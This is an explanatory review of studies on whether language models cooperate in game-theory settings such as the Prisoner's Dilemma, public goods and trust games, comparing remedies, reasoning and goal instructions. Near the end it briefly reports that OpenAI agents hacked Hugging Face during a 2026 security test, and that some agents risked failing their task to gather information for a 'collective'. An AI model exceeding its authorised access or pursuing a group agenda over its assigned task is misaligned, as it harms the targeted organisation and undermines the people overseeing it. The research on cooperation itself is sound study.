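Without a remedy, this selection lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02, because the more cooperative models earned less and died out. With repetition it raised the score from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation or contracts to almost exactly 1. Tewolde and colleagues did not run the simulation for reputation, where each model's payoff depends on a changing series of partners rather than one fixed match-up.

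A model's success can depend on partners that later disappear. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B began with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest.

These near-perfect scores do not make cooperation dominant. The models in the simulation do not learn, and selection acts only on the six present at the start, most of which return cooperation when a remedy is in place. If nearly everyone in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always defected, an agent that opened with cooperation would get 0 in the first round where a defector would get 1. It would rarely meet a partner with whom it could make up the loss, so selection would remove it. Tewolde's group also leave open how well the remedies would work against agents fine-tuned to defeat them.

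### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

CoopEval's theorem guarantees only that a cooperative equilibrium exists under each remedy, and the agents still have to find their way to it.

Weak incentives cannot explain the low scores under repetition. If the other players use grim trigger, cooperating is the better choice when the chance of another round is above a certain threshold:

| Game | Chance of another round needed | Score under repetition |
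|---|---|---|
| Traveler's Dilemma | 1/4 | 0.36 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/2 | 0.77 |
| Public goods | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| Trust (the partner) | 5/8 | 0.89 |

The actual chance was 80%, well above all four thresholds. The models also did worse in the Traveler's Dilemma, where cooperation needs the least patience, than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the Traveler's Dilemma and the public goods game, before any partner had given them a reason to.

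Contracts probably did best because once everyone has signed a good one, cooperation is dominant and an agent doesn't need to predict what its partners will do. The models' proposals made cooperation at least weakly dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two games in which contracts scored highest. Not every model had to write a good contract, since they could vote for one that worked.

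In the Traveler's Dilemma, a contract can make cooperation an equilibrium without making it a dominant strategy. If sellers are fined 2 points for naming any price below 5, it is an equilibrium for both to name 5. But against a seller who names 4, naming 3 still earns 3 after the fine, while naming 5 earns 2. A fine of 4 makes 5 the best price whatever the other seller does. The contracts Claude proposed for this game usually made cooperation only an equilibrium.

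Mediators cannot make delegation dominant in every game. If only one of two players delegates, a CoopEval mediator plays a fixed action for it. Delegating can therefore be weakly dominant only if that action was already the best reply to everything the partner might do. The investor in the trust game has no such action, because trusting earns more when the partner shares (10 versus 6) and refusing earns more when the partner keeps the returns (4 versus 0).

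Dominance is only part of the explanation. Mediation had its lowest score in the public goods game, even though delegation can be weakly dominant there. One reason may be that larger groups are more likely to include GPT-4o or Qwen3-30B, which did not delegate reliably. 44% of possible pairs contain neither model, compared with 30% of possible groups of three. After selection had removed the weaker models, mediation did as well as contracts.

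GPT-4o sometimes recognised that an action was dominant but still chose at random between it and another action, saying it wanted to "stay unpredictable". An agent gains nothing by hiding a dominant action, because that action is the best reply even to a partner who has predicted it. Unpredictability helps in games like rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent who can predict a move can beat it. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, each 10 percentage points of probability that an agent puts on the dominated action lowers its expected payoff by 0.1 points. GPT-4o also often wrote about balancing exploration against exploitation, although an agent that plays only once has no later round in which to use what it discovers.

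### Why reputation did worst

The models cooperated less when they had the full record than when they had the short one. In theory, the full record should work better, because it shows whether a past defection was a justified punishment.

Other changes also had surprising effects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, with these average payoffs (2 is the payoff from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection):

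| Setting | Short record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Three past rounds, 80% chance of another | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| Two past rounds, 80% chance of another | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Three past rounds, 70% chance of another | 1.54 | 1.47 |

The models cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though this should weaken the incentive to cooperate. Tewolde's group suggest that models may handle long histories badly, which would explain why they cooperated more with a shorter history, but not the effect of a lower chance of another round.

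The results for Stag Hunt, included as a check, suggest that long records are not the main obstacle. Two players who both hunted the stag got 5 points each. The models averaged 4.96 with the short record and 4.89 with the full one, the highest averages of any remedy. Contracts gave the lowest, 4.33. In Stag Hunt, an agent only has to be convinced by the record that its partner will cooperate, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it must also expect future partners to reward it for cooperating now.

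The models gave one another little reason to expect that cooperation would be returned. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners with no history yet. Against partners who had just defected, they defected 80–100% of the time. In their written reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of decisions under the reputation mechanism, and hardly ever mentioned returning a favour. Changing partners also let a few defectors affect everyone, because agents that punish defectors damage their own records.

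### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Two studies from 2025 reported that models that reason at length before answering cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four companies in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Company | Model without reasoning | Model with reasoning |
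|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | The same model with extended thinking: 96 |

GPT-4o's cooperation rate in a one-round public goods game fell from 96% when it wrote out no intermediate reasoning steps to 33% when it wrote out 15.

Li and Shirado interpret this as a lack of social intelligence. In a single round, however, defection is dominant, so a model that aims only for its own points is right to defect, and reasoning makes it more likely to see this. The criticism has more force when the game repeats. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o companions, but the more o1 agents a group contained,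 the less it earned. (The prompt for the first round did not mention that there would be others.)

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and each received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Before contributing, each agent joined one of two groups. In one group, members could pay 1 token after contributing to give another member 1 token or take 3 from them.

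If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens ends up about 15 tokens better off than if it had contributed them, because it gets back only 1.6/7 of each token it contributes. Six punishment tokens from the others are enough to cancel that gain. The models seldom punished, and every one of them gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded.

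Conventional models contributed 14 to 19 tokens on average and never gave 5 or fewer, the threshold for free-riding. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and 69% of its contributions were free-riding. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

In CoopEval, however, Gemini 3 Flash defected both with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, so even models that answer without reasoning have learned to defect. Another possible explanation is that CoopEval's prompts told the models to maximise their points, while the two earlier studies gave them no goal.

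### How much depends on the instruction?

GPT-4o played the Prisoner's Dilemma in both CoopEval and Li and Shirado's study, with payoffs that differed only by a factor of 100. Li and Shirado gave it no goal, and it cooperated in 95% of trials. It cooperated only about half the time in CoopEval, which told it to maximise its points. But CoopEval also told it to think step by step, so the instruction to maximise points may not explain the whole drop.

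The public goods games allow a rough estimate of each effect, because a contributor gets back half of its contribution in both studies. GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time with neither a goal nor reasoning steps, 33% with 15 reasoning steps but no goal, and about 20% with both in CoopEval. For this model, reasoning seems to reduce cooperation more than the goal instruction does, although the studies also differed in group size and wording. This may be partly because GPT-4o infers a goal when it isn't given one. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, its reasoning began with clarifying the objective and ended with ensuring its self-interest.

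Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating when it reasoned without a stated goal, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected when told to maximise its points. Either the instruction or the newer model's training could explain the difference.

The same instruction has not always produced defection. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) told three older models to get as many points as possible in the long run, then had them play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. These opponents did not respond to the agent's moves, so defecting in every round would earn the most. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 still forgave opponents that defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 exploited every opponent except the one that always cooperated. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 therefore failed to follow the instruction, perhaps because they did not identify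 the strategy that would earn the most.

More recent models can also cooperate at high rates. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) matched its prompts to earlier experiments with people and found that openly available models generally cooperated more than the human players had. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and several models more than 80%. So CoopEval's finding that modern models defect by default does not hold for every model and prompt.

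To isolate the effect of an instruction, researchers have to vary it while keeping the model and the game the same. The OpenSocialJax experiments did this with GPT-6-Luna, a newer model than any in CoopEval, using instructions alone to produce cooperators and defectors. Instructions have limits, though. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told agents not to exploit anyone, but the agents still defected in most rounds. Agents can also take risks for a group without being asked. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a security test, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some of them risked failing their own task to gather information for the "collective".

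Tewolde's group had a good reason to tell the models to maximise their points, because an agent that also values its partner's points may not face a dilemma at all. With the instruction in place, cooperation is better evidence that a remedy works among selfish agents. The models' written reasons fit this reading. When a remedy was available, they most often justified their choices by their own payoff or by what a rational partner would do. (GPT-5.2 sorted these reasons into categories, and a model's stated reasons need not be what actually determined its choice.)

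An owner who leaves the instruction out may get an agent that cooperates without any remedy but is easy to exploit. In CoopEval's unmodified games, GPT-4o's average score was −0.13, so its occasional cooperation left it worse off than if everyone had defected.
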